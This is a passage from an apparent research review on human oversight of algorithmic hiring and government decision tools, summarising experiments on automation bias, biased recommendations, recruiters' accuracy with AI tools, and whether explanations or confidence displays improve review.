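Their remedy is to plant wrong recommendations and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of cases are planted, a $40 bonus makes the same check worthwhile and costs about $1 per case on average, however good the tool is. An employer could give low scores to invented applicants with excellent résumés. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's natural mistakes, or reviewers may learn to spot them. The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct output to a wrong one. Recruiters do, so rewarding only catches could encourage more harmful overrides.

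A reviewer can accept an AI's work unchecked without being lazy or prone to automation bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a fully rational worker who weighs her own gains and losses, which differ from her institution's. In the model, a small difference in checking ability can lead her to accept the AI's work instead of verifying it. In hiring, the wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the loss, rather than the worker or her institution.

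Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, are more optimistic. In their model, as the AI improves, people with limited time spend less time on each project and complete more projects. Total performance rises as long as they judge the AI's ability accurately, but can fall if they overestimate it. However, the model measures total output, and an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects doesn't benefit from that, even if the employer is happy to process twice as many applications with slightly less care.

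Employers could also have people review only the cases where the tool is uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. This fits the break-even condition, because if the tool errs in 40% of uncertain cases, d needs to be only 1.5 times f. But confident errors would go unreviewed, including those of a filter that rejects everyone with a seven-month gap and never marks a case as uncertain.

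### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgment of a particular recommendation, or case review. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments permit high-stakes tools on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations of the tool's output reliably solves the problem.
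3. The condition therefore leaves most of the tool's harms in place.
4. It nevertheless reassures legislators, courts and the public, so governments adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
5. When a tool causes harm, its owner and vendor can blame the front-line worker who used it.

He concludes that these requirements can be worse than useless, because they protect faulty tools and the people who chose them.

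Green illustrates the false reassurance with *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because a score that is not allowed to change a sentence has no use, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

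His example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. Madeleine Elish calls someone in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", a term TechDispatch also uses, because the worker takes the blame and protects the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

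Some of the steps are better supported than others. Green cites a large body of research for the claim that people review badly, but he also notes that child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. The break-even condition also suggests that the claim can't hold for every tool. If a tool is wrong 96% of the time, a detective who rejected every match would be right far more often than the tool, so in the Detroit case review was possible but didn't happen. The claim about reassurance is the hardest to test. The Wisconsin court clearly relied on judges' discretion, but nobody knows whether it would have barred COMPAS if judges had lacked that discretion.

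Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, including experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval. He argues that better reviewers alone would not be enough, because effective quality control only makes a tool with an unjust purpose harder to oppose.

### Accountability, contestability and dignity

Crootof and her co-authors list several roles a person can play besides improving accuracy, such as giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and ensuring that someone is accountable. They want lawmakers to decide which role the human should play, and to regulate the person and the tool as one system.

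Accountability is a weak reply to Green if the reviewer has no real control. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Naming such a person as responsible lets the public blame someone but doesn't give anyone the power to prevent the harm.

Contestability is a stronger reply. *Legibility, answerability, and refusal* describes it as the ability to reach a human with the authority to review and change an automated outcome. An applicant who appeals can supply information the tool lacked, which makes its errors easier to catch. If people with a good case are more likely to appeal, the tool's error rate among appeals will be higher than average, and reviewers can more easily fix at least as many errors as they introduce. Green objects that appeals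 come after the harm and that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Applicants who don't know that software scored them are unlikely to try.

The argument from dignity is that nobody should lose a job or a benefit unless another person has considered the case. That could justify review even if it added no accuracy, but it doesn't justify a recruiter approving 300 recommendations in an hour, since she has hardly considered anyone. And if careful review results in 40 fewer correct decisions per 1,000, some applicants lose interviews they should have had so that everyone can have the right to a human reader.

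### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply to Green by asking what a reviewer would need in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system or its effects. A button that does nothing doesn't count, and neither does an override that her manager routinely ignores.
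- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and someone who meets all four is effective. This partly supports Green, because it means that it is a mistake to blame a reviewer who lacked power or knowledge.

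The recruiter who approves 300 recommendations in an hour has causal power but little epistemic access, and by the end her self-control is doubtful. Her intentions may also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates, when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. A reviewer who must file a report to explain each override may also let errors pass instead.

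The four conditions help an employer find out why a review is failing, but meeting them doesn't establish that the review works. "Sufficient" knowledge has no fixed threshold, and a well-trained, rested and conscientious recruiter can still worsen more decisions than she improves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework that builds on the conditions, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It also argues that reviews of individual cases need to be combined with oversight of the whole system.

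## Experiments with people reviewing hiring recommendations

Researchers have tested how people use hiring recommendations by controlling which candidates they see and what advice they get. In an American experiment, people closely followed a biased tool's recommendations. In a European experiment, HR and banking staff mostly disregarded the tool's grades, but its bias still changed whom they chose.

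### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) has usable data from 528 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and the pay didn't depend on how well they chose. When asked how much experience they had of hiring and managing staff, they most often answered "a small amount".

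Each participant read a short description of a job, such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper, and then had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. The four candidates being compared were all men. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The résumés indicated this through names and membership of student and ethnic associations. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them so that the researchers could pick four of nearly equal quality for each job. The fifth résumé was for a different occupation, to catch participants who weren't paying attention.

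Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with three kinds of advice in random order. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended two candidates from the same group. For moderately biased advice, the researchers ran résumés through three language models, measured how often the models favored white candidates, and used those rates either as measured or with the groups swapped. The researchers set all the recommendations in advance, so no participant used a working tool.

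Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that white candidates got two of the three places.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
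| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ detectably from the tool's rates. Advice that favoured non-white candidates moved choices about as far as advice that favoured white ones, so participants were not just using the tool as an excuse to act on an existing prejudice.

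The 90% figure means that each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white candidate about 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. The rules of the task made a ratio below 0.5 impossible. Even the moderate bias, which imitates the bias of real models, gives a ratio of about 0.71 for well-paid jobs, below the four-fifths line.

News coverage has overstated the result. Norton (2026) reported it under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time*, but the participants were an online panel, and 90% is how often the favoured group got two of the three places under the most extreme advice. Someone who ignored the advice and chose at random among the qualified candidates would produce that outcome 50% of the time. The figure also leaves out careless participants. The researchers started with 2,300 scenarios and dropped 345 in which people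 chose the unqualified candidate, whom the tool never recommended, and another 429 because of an error in the early advice, which left 1,526.

Strictly speaking, the participants showed imitation rather than automation bias, because no single recommendation was wrong. Picking two white candidates and one Black candidate from four equally good candidates was a defensible choice. Each participant saw only one severely biased set, so even a careful reviewer would struggle to catch the discrimination by checking individual cases.

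### Bias tests and doubts about the tool

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures of high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test before choosing were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs.

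This supports bias training less strongly than it seems to. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The researchers also found no sign that the test changed how closely people followed the advice. It seems to have made their choices less stereotypical in general, which is different from helping them resist a biased tool. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices either. The researchers had concealed that the study was about race, and taking a test on race and status may simply have revealed this.

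Doubting the tool did not reliably protect people from its influence. Participants rated the quality and importance of the advice afterwards. When the tool severely favoured non-white candidates, those who rated its advice as poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs than when they had no advice. Among those who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias moved choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of bias. The analysis was exploratory and relied on these later ratings, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, it is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies on reviewers' awareness.

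### HR and banking staff with a "fair" or a "generic" tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with people who make such decisions for a living. To create a pool of applicants, the researchers had more than 500 people in Italy and Germany spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They trained models to predict who would do best.

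The "generic" hiring model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The generic model was correct for 91% of applicants and the fair model for 85%, though both figures may be too high because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a final test.

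In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries chose between applicants. About a third had no tool, a third had the fair tool and a third had the generic tool. Each HR participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and "hired" one from each. Their pay, about €6 on average, depended on how many sums one of their hires had got right. The bankers chose borrowers and were paid based on how much one of those borrowers repaid.

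The screen showed each applicant's characteristics, the tool's grade for each one, and an overall grade. Participants had already stated which characteristics mattered to them, and they saw the tool's preferences in the same format as their own. The researchers warned participants with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair tool that it would prevent discrimination.

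Participants mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the generic one, despite the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by following either tool every time, and as a group they earned no more with a tool than without. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they rejected advice that was better than their own judgment at the task they were paid for.

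The generic tool's bias nevertheless affected their choices. Without a tool, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair tool removed the preference for women but did not reduce the preference for Germans. With the generic tool, participants chose against women and against Italians.

A weak influence can do this if it always favours the same group. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 pairs, each with a man and an equally good woman, and the tool recommends the man every time. The reviewers follow it in 100 pairs and ignore it in the other 900, where they choose men and women equally often. Men get 550 of the jobs and women 450, an impact ratio of 0.82. Even if reviewers override the tool often, the bias remains unless they do so more often when it favours a man.

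The participants' own preferences also affected whom they chose. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people showed selective adherence, following the generic tool more when it agreed with them. Their direct test gives this only limited support, because stated preferences had about the same influence on choices whether people had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. The simpler reading is that people brought the same biases to every condition and the generic tool added biases of its own.

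The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held small workshops with them. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and did not want to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, at least when the employer's interests conflict with fairness. This is a problem for lawmakers who rely on them to protect applicants.

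The volunteers also believed they were better than a tool at judging "soft" qualities, and they doubted that it could grade an interview. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but their wish for feedback fits the main result, since the task gave participants no way to discover that the tool was outperforming them.

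### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment is still unusual because it tested professional recruiters on a task with known right answers. He hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing platform at their normal rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They thought they were doing ordinary work for a consultancy.

Each recruiter screened 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could mark every decision right or wrong. He randomly gave recruiters a nearly perfect tool, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no tool, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were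 practice, with feedback after each. The results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Decisions that followed the tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 |

There is fairly strong evidence that recruiters with the 85% tool put in less effort than those with the 75% tool, but much weaker evidence for the famous finding that they did worse because the better tool let them "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no tool, while those with the 85% tool spent no extra time. On yes/no decisions, the accuracy of the two groups with tools differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance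 (p ≈ 0.5). The difference approached significance (p ≈ 0.05) only on a ten-point scale that also gave recruiters credit for being confident when right.

Employers have more reason to care how recruiters using the tool compared with the tool alone. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74% of the time, about 11 points below the tool by itself. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. With this tool it was, at least for accuracy, since the recruiters would have made fewer mistakes by approving every recommendation.

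A rough calculation suggests why recruiters did worse than the 85% tool alone. Per 1,000 applications, the tool made about 150 errors and recruiters overrode it about 261 times. To end up at 74% accuracy, they must have corrected roughly 78 errors and reversed about 183 correct recommendations. They therefore caught about half the tool's errors but reversed more than a fifth of its correct recommendations. To match the tool's accuracy while catching that many errors, they could have reversed only about one in eleven. These figures are uncertain, since the same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe.

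Experienced recruiters gained more than less experienced ones from the weaker tool, but less from the nearly perfect one. The 75% tool raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by about 3 points and hardly changed that of the less experienced. The nearly perfect tool raised accuracy by 11 points among experienced recruiters and 17 among the less experienced. Experienced recruiters were more willing to trust their own judgment, which helped only when the tool made mistakes they could correct.

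Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with recruiters. Harvard's HBS AI Institute still describes the experiment as foundational research, which is fair for the question it tested. But a one-point difference is not enough reason for an employer to buy a worse tool.

### Why one experiment found 90% and another 55%

The results of Wilson and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre look contradictory, and people quote them for opposite purposes, but the conflict comes partly from the different measures they use. Wilson and colleagues' 90% is the chance that a favoured racial group got two of three places under severe advice. The Joint Research Centre's 55% is the share of pairs in which someone chose the higher-graded applicant. Neither is the share of recommendations people accepted. Chance alone would give about 50% in both tasks, so the severe advice moved choices by about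 40 percentage points, still far more than the 5 or so by which the grades moved them.

The candidates probably explain much of the difference. Wilson and her co-authors made the four qualified candidates as similar as they could, so a participant with a minute per résumé had little reason to prefer one over another or to disagree with the tool. The European applicants differed visibly in education, age, income and interview score. A manager who thinks education matters most has a reason to reject the tool's choice if only the other applicant has a degree. Advice may work mainly as a tie-breaker. It would then have the most influence on close calls, where reviewers are least able to say what the tool got wrong.

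The format of the advice could have widened the gap. The American participants saw who was recommended, while the Europeans saw a grade for every characteristic and could find exactly where they disagreed with the tool. Someone who considers income irrelevant could see that the tool had given an applicant two pluses for it, and discount those pluses. The Europeans had also just written down their own preferences, which may have made them keener to stick to them.

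The difference in pay is a less convincing explanation. The Americans earned the same whatever they chose, so copying the tool was an easy way to finish. The Europeans' pay depended on their choices, which gave them a reason to think, but most of them would have earned more by following the tool. Paying for performance can encourage people to follow good advice only if they know it is good, and these participants had no feedback from which they could learn this.

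Professional pride may also have contributed. HR staff believe that judging applicants is their skill, and Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters overrode even a nearly perfect tool. But Wilson and colleagues found that hiring experience made no detectable difference, though their participants came from a general online panel, which probably included few career recruiters.

Dell'Acqua's figures are inconclusive because his measure of following the tool includes agreement by coincidence. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and never sees the tool would still agree with an 85% accurate one in about two-thirds of cases, if their errors were unrelated. The 74% rate of following he reports is not far above that.

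No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. A useful next step would be to give the American résumés to paid recruiters, then repeat the task with candidates of unequal quality. Until then, the 55% can't be cited as proof that an employer's recruiters judge independently, nor the 90% as the rate at which recruiters accept a tool's recommendations without scrutiny. In both experiments, though, a biased tool made reviewers' choices more biased in the same direction.

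### Experiments inside real recruitment

The most direct field test took place at Lead for Ghana, a charity that recruits teaching fellows. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott registered the design in advance (*Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Applicants answer six open questions, the charity's evaluators score each answer from 1 to 6, and applicants who average at least 3 advance to in-depth interviews. The researchers had GPT-4 score the answers by the same criteria and randomly assigned applications to four groups: evaluators alone, evaluators who saw GPT-4's scores, evaluators who saw its scores and reasons, and GPT-4 alone.

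The design covers the main comparisons that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends: a human alone, a human with only a prediction, and a human with a prediction and reasons. It also tests the tool alone, which is necessary to tell whether the reviewer adds anything.

Awuah and colleagues report that full automation worked best, raising later hiring success by 11 percentage points (73%) over evaluators alone, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 26%. Giving evaluators GPT-4's help improved neither outcomes nor productivity, because they systematically disregarded it. They thought GPT-4 couldn't tell good signs of a future teacher from bad ones.

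This looks much more like the European result than the American one, and it involved a language model, working evaluators and real jobs. The design may have contributed, because evaluators entered their own scores before they saw GPT-4's and could then revise them. This order protects their judgment from the tool's influence, but it also means they have to admit a mistake each time they accept its advice. The charity normally uses only 10 to 15 evaluators, so a few stubborn people could matter a lot. The registered plan was also to judge the applicants who passed screening by their scores in the charity's interviews, so GPT-4 may have been better at finding people who interview well, but not necessarily at finding good teachers.

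Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared recruiters with a commercial tool on 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The recruiters and the tool scored the interviews independently, so the study tests the judgment a reviewer would bring to a recommendation, but not the review itself. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had jobs a year later and how senior those jobs were. The share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the tool's scores than on the recruiters' shortlist.

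The recruiters' mistakes followed patterns. Their scores, and how well those scores predicted careers, varied with the time of day. Their view of an applicant's first answer influenced how they scored later ones, and they bunched their scores together, which made strong and weak applicants harder to tell apart. An override by a reviewer with these habits could easily be worse than the recommendation it replaces. The career measure is also imperfect because it partly reflects other employers' decisions, and those employers may share the tool's preferences.

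Software can also help when it makes no recommendation. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The AI agent gave recruiters different information to judge but no score to over-rely on, though the interviewer still influences what they hear.

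### What a laboratory task cannot show

One of the best reasons for having a reviewer is that she may have information the tool lacks, and laboratory tasks remove that advantage. Gaudeul and colleagues gave their models only information that participants could also see, to make the comparison fair. A recruiter might do much better if she could phone a former manager than if she saw only six characteristics on a screen. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people weigh advice than of how much a well-informed reviewer could add.

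These experiments may also make review look easier than it is. Wilson's participants judged four sets of résumés, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour. Neither group had several hundred applications to review, a hiring manager pressing them to meet a deadline, or a colleague who would complain about an override. The tools in the experiments also made frequent errors or had an extreme bias, because researchers need enough errors to study. A reviewer who sees one serious error a month may stop looking for them, and a single session can't capture that.

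The participants also don't help set the criteria or search for candidates, as recruiters do in the studies by Surati and colleagues and Kaya and Bogers. The researchers set the criteria in advance, and the candidates are already on the screen when the participants start. In real recruitment, applicants can drop out before a reviewer sees them, and even careful review can't bring them back. Avery and colleagues found that requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and that women were less likely than men to complete one.

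The form of the advice is changing too. Wilson's participants saw simulated recommendations, the European tool displayed plus and minus signs, and the Ghanaian evaluators used a model from 2023. Recruiters can now ask a chatbot why it prefers one applicant, object to the answer, and get a fluent reply. This exchange might help them find the chatbot's errors, or it might persuade them to accept a recommendation they were right to reject. None of these experiments tested which effect it has.

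## Experiments with public officials and tests of ways to improve review

A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but a benefit claimant or a defendant usually faces only one authority. Researchers have therefore tested whether officials follow bad algorithmic advice, and whether they follow it more readily about some people than others. They have also tried to help reviewers use advice better, but the most popular methods have had little effect on average.

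### Predictions about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, both with ordinary citizens, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

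Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as no evidence of automation bias, but they measured something narrower than the usual definition. If people accept 60% of bad predictions from an algorithm and 60% from an expert, the comparison shows no bias, yet most of the bad predictions still get through. The result suggests that people don't defer to an algorithm more than to an expert, but it doesn't measure how many errors an agency's staff would catch.

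The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. They did the same with the expert's advice, so replacing the software with a human expert would not solve the problem.

In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants did the task and showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal may have made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from other citizens in training and experience, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If the scandal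 was the cause, this alertness may not last.

### Police officers and advice they disagree with

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested how 124 Dutch police officers responded to advice that went against their experience. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose where to intercept the offenders. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places on offer. Earlier interviews with officers had shown which place most would favour. For the robbery, it was the one near the highway, because cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the expected place or the other one, and sometimes gave a short reason.

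Officers rated advice as about 0.4 points more trustworthy, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it matched the expected judgment. Giving a reason added about 0.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.33). Each extra point of trust raised by roughly 28% the odds that an officer followed the advice, though this estimate is imprecise.

In the experiment by Selten and colleagues, unexplained advice that went against the expected judgment scored 4.73, above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 5.26 for advice that agreed with it. This is a milder result than their statement that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The researchers left a group that had received no recommendation out of their analysis, so the results don't show how far the advice changed anyone's choice. And since neither place was the correct answer, we can't tell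 whether officers who rejected the advice were right or just stubborn.

Officers who check a tool's advice against their experience can catch its mistakes when that experience is sound, but this does not protect against advice that reflects their own prejudices. If a model trained on past arrests keeps directing patrols to a neighbourhood that officers already suspect, they have little reason to object.

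### How a risk score can change the decision itself

Many public decisions have no right answer, because the official has to balance risk against something else, such as a defendant's liberty. The break-even condition for review doesn't cover these decisions, since it assumes that every case has a right answer. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk against other concerns, as well as their estimate of the risk.

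They recruited 2,140 people online. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered government loans for home improvements. Within each group, some participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, from 0% to 100%, and some didn't. The algorithm never recommended a decision. A quarter of participants only predicted risk, while the others only made decisions, because asking one person to do both would have drawn attention to risk even without the algorithm. Green and Chen then used the average prediction about each defendant or applicant to stand for the risk that the decision-makers perceived. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

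log-odds of detention or refusal = a + b × risk + c × tool + d × (risk × tool)

Here "tool" is 1 for people who saw the algorithm's estimate and 0 for everyone else. If the algorithm only improves people's estimates, c and d should both be zero, since two people who estimate the risk at 30% should decide alike whether or not they saw the algorithm's estimate. If c is positive, people who saw the estimate are stricter at every level of risk. If d is positive, they become stricter more quickly as risk rises.

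In the loan cases, participants who saw the estimate were stricter at every level of risk. In simulations, this change reduced government aid by 8.3% compared with a tool that only improved estimates. In the pretrial cases, participants became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Predicted risk already differed by race, so giving it more weight could widen the gap even if participants made no distinction between Black and white defendants with the same risk.

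The 1.9% is small, and the participants were not judges or loan officers. The method also assumes that participants who made decisions perceived the same risks as those who made predictions, although only the predictors could earn a bonus for accuracy. Even so, an agency could easily miss such a change. The tool makes no recommendation to override, so a log of overrides would be empty, and a test of accuracy would show that the tool had improved people's predictions.

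Experienced officials can respond unevenly to the same kind of information. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment on simulated sentencing, in which a risk assessment made 340 judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. Caseworkers also seem to use scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This may not be a mistake, because a mid-range score gives a caseworker little reason to change her mind.

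The participants in these studies all received a score, a prediction or a recommended place, and none used a language model to summarise a public consultation or draft advice for a minister. The closest evidence on those tasks comes from research outside government.

### Pooled results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

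| Combination compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
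| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average an organisation would have done better still by using the stronger of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% accurate tool fit the same pattern.

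The comparison with "the better of the two" is strict, because a benefits agency has to choose its procedure before it knows whether its staff or the tool will do better, and whichever does better may have been partly lucky. The results also varied enormously, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular office. But the finding about relative ability has probably become more important, because AI has improved a great deal since June 2023. When a tool becomes better than the people who review it, the bottom row of the table applies to their work.

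Policy analysts' writing with a language model falls in the row for creating content, where the average was positive but based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A good average score for written work also wouldn't help a minister much if the summary they received omitted an important objection.

Researchers have studied automation bias for longer in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who use AI, cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software makes a wrong judgment 26% more likely. If doctors would misjudge 20% of cases without advice, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable, so the medical figure may not apply in a benefits office.

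### Explanations and displays of confidence

Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether human-AI combinations did better when the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence. Neither made a significant difference. These features may be so popular because employers can add them to a screen cheaply and vendors can cite them as proof of transparency.

An AI's explanations can make its bad advice more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more of the AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. People and the AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

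Explanations of an AI's output seem to help when a person can check them easily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws, cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the output takes little effort compared with doing the task alone. For example, a recruiter can check "Rejected because he has no forklift licence" by looking for the licence on the résumé. "Work history suggests low commitment" gives her nothing to look up, but it may still sound convincing.

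Displays of confidence may be more useful for deciding which cases go to a person, as Agarwal and colleagues found. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could be negative.

### People who choose not to see the explanation

An explanation also has no effect on a reviewer who doesn't open it. In the loan experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants could choose whether to open the explanation. *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people took part online. Each acted as a loan officer for a private American lender and considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who wanted real $10,000 loans. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the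 other's above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation or override it.

*Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that some participants received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received $1 if the loan was repaid. About 80% of all participants asked to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% asked for an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

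When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two groups almost vanished, so the people paid for repayment were not just saving time. They had a financial reason to follow the AI, and they preferred not to know whether it penalised women or non-white borrowers because learning that it did would have made following it uncomfortable.

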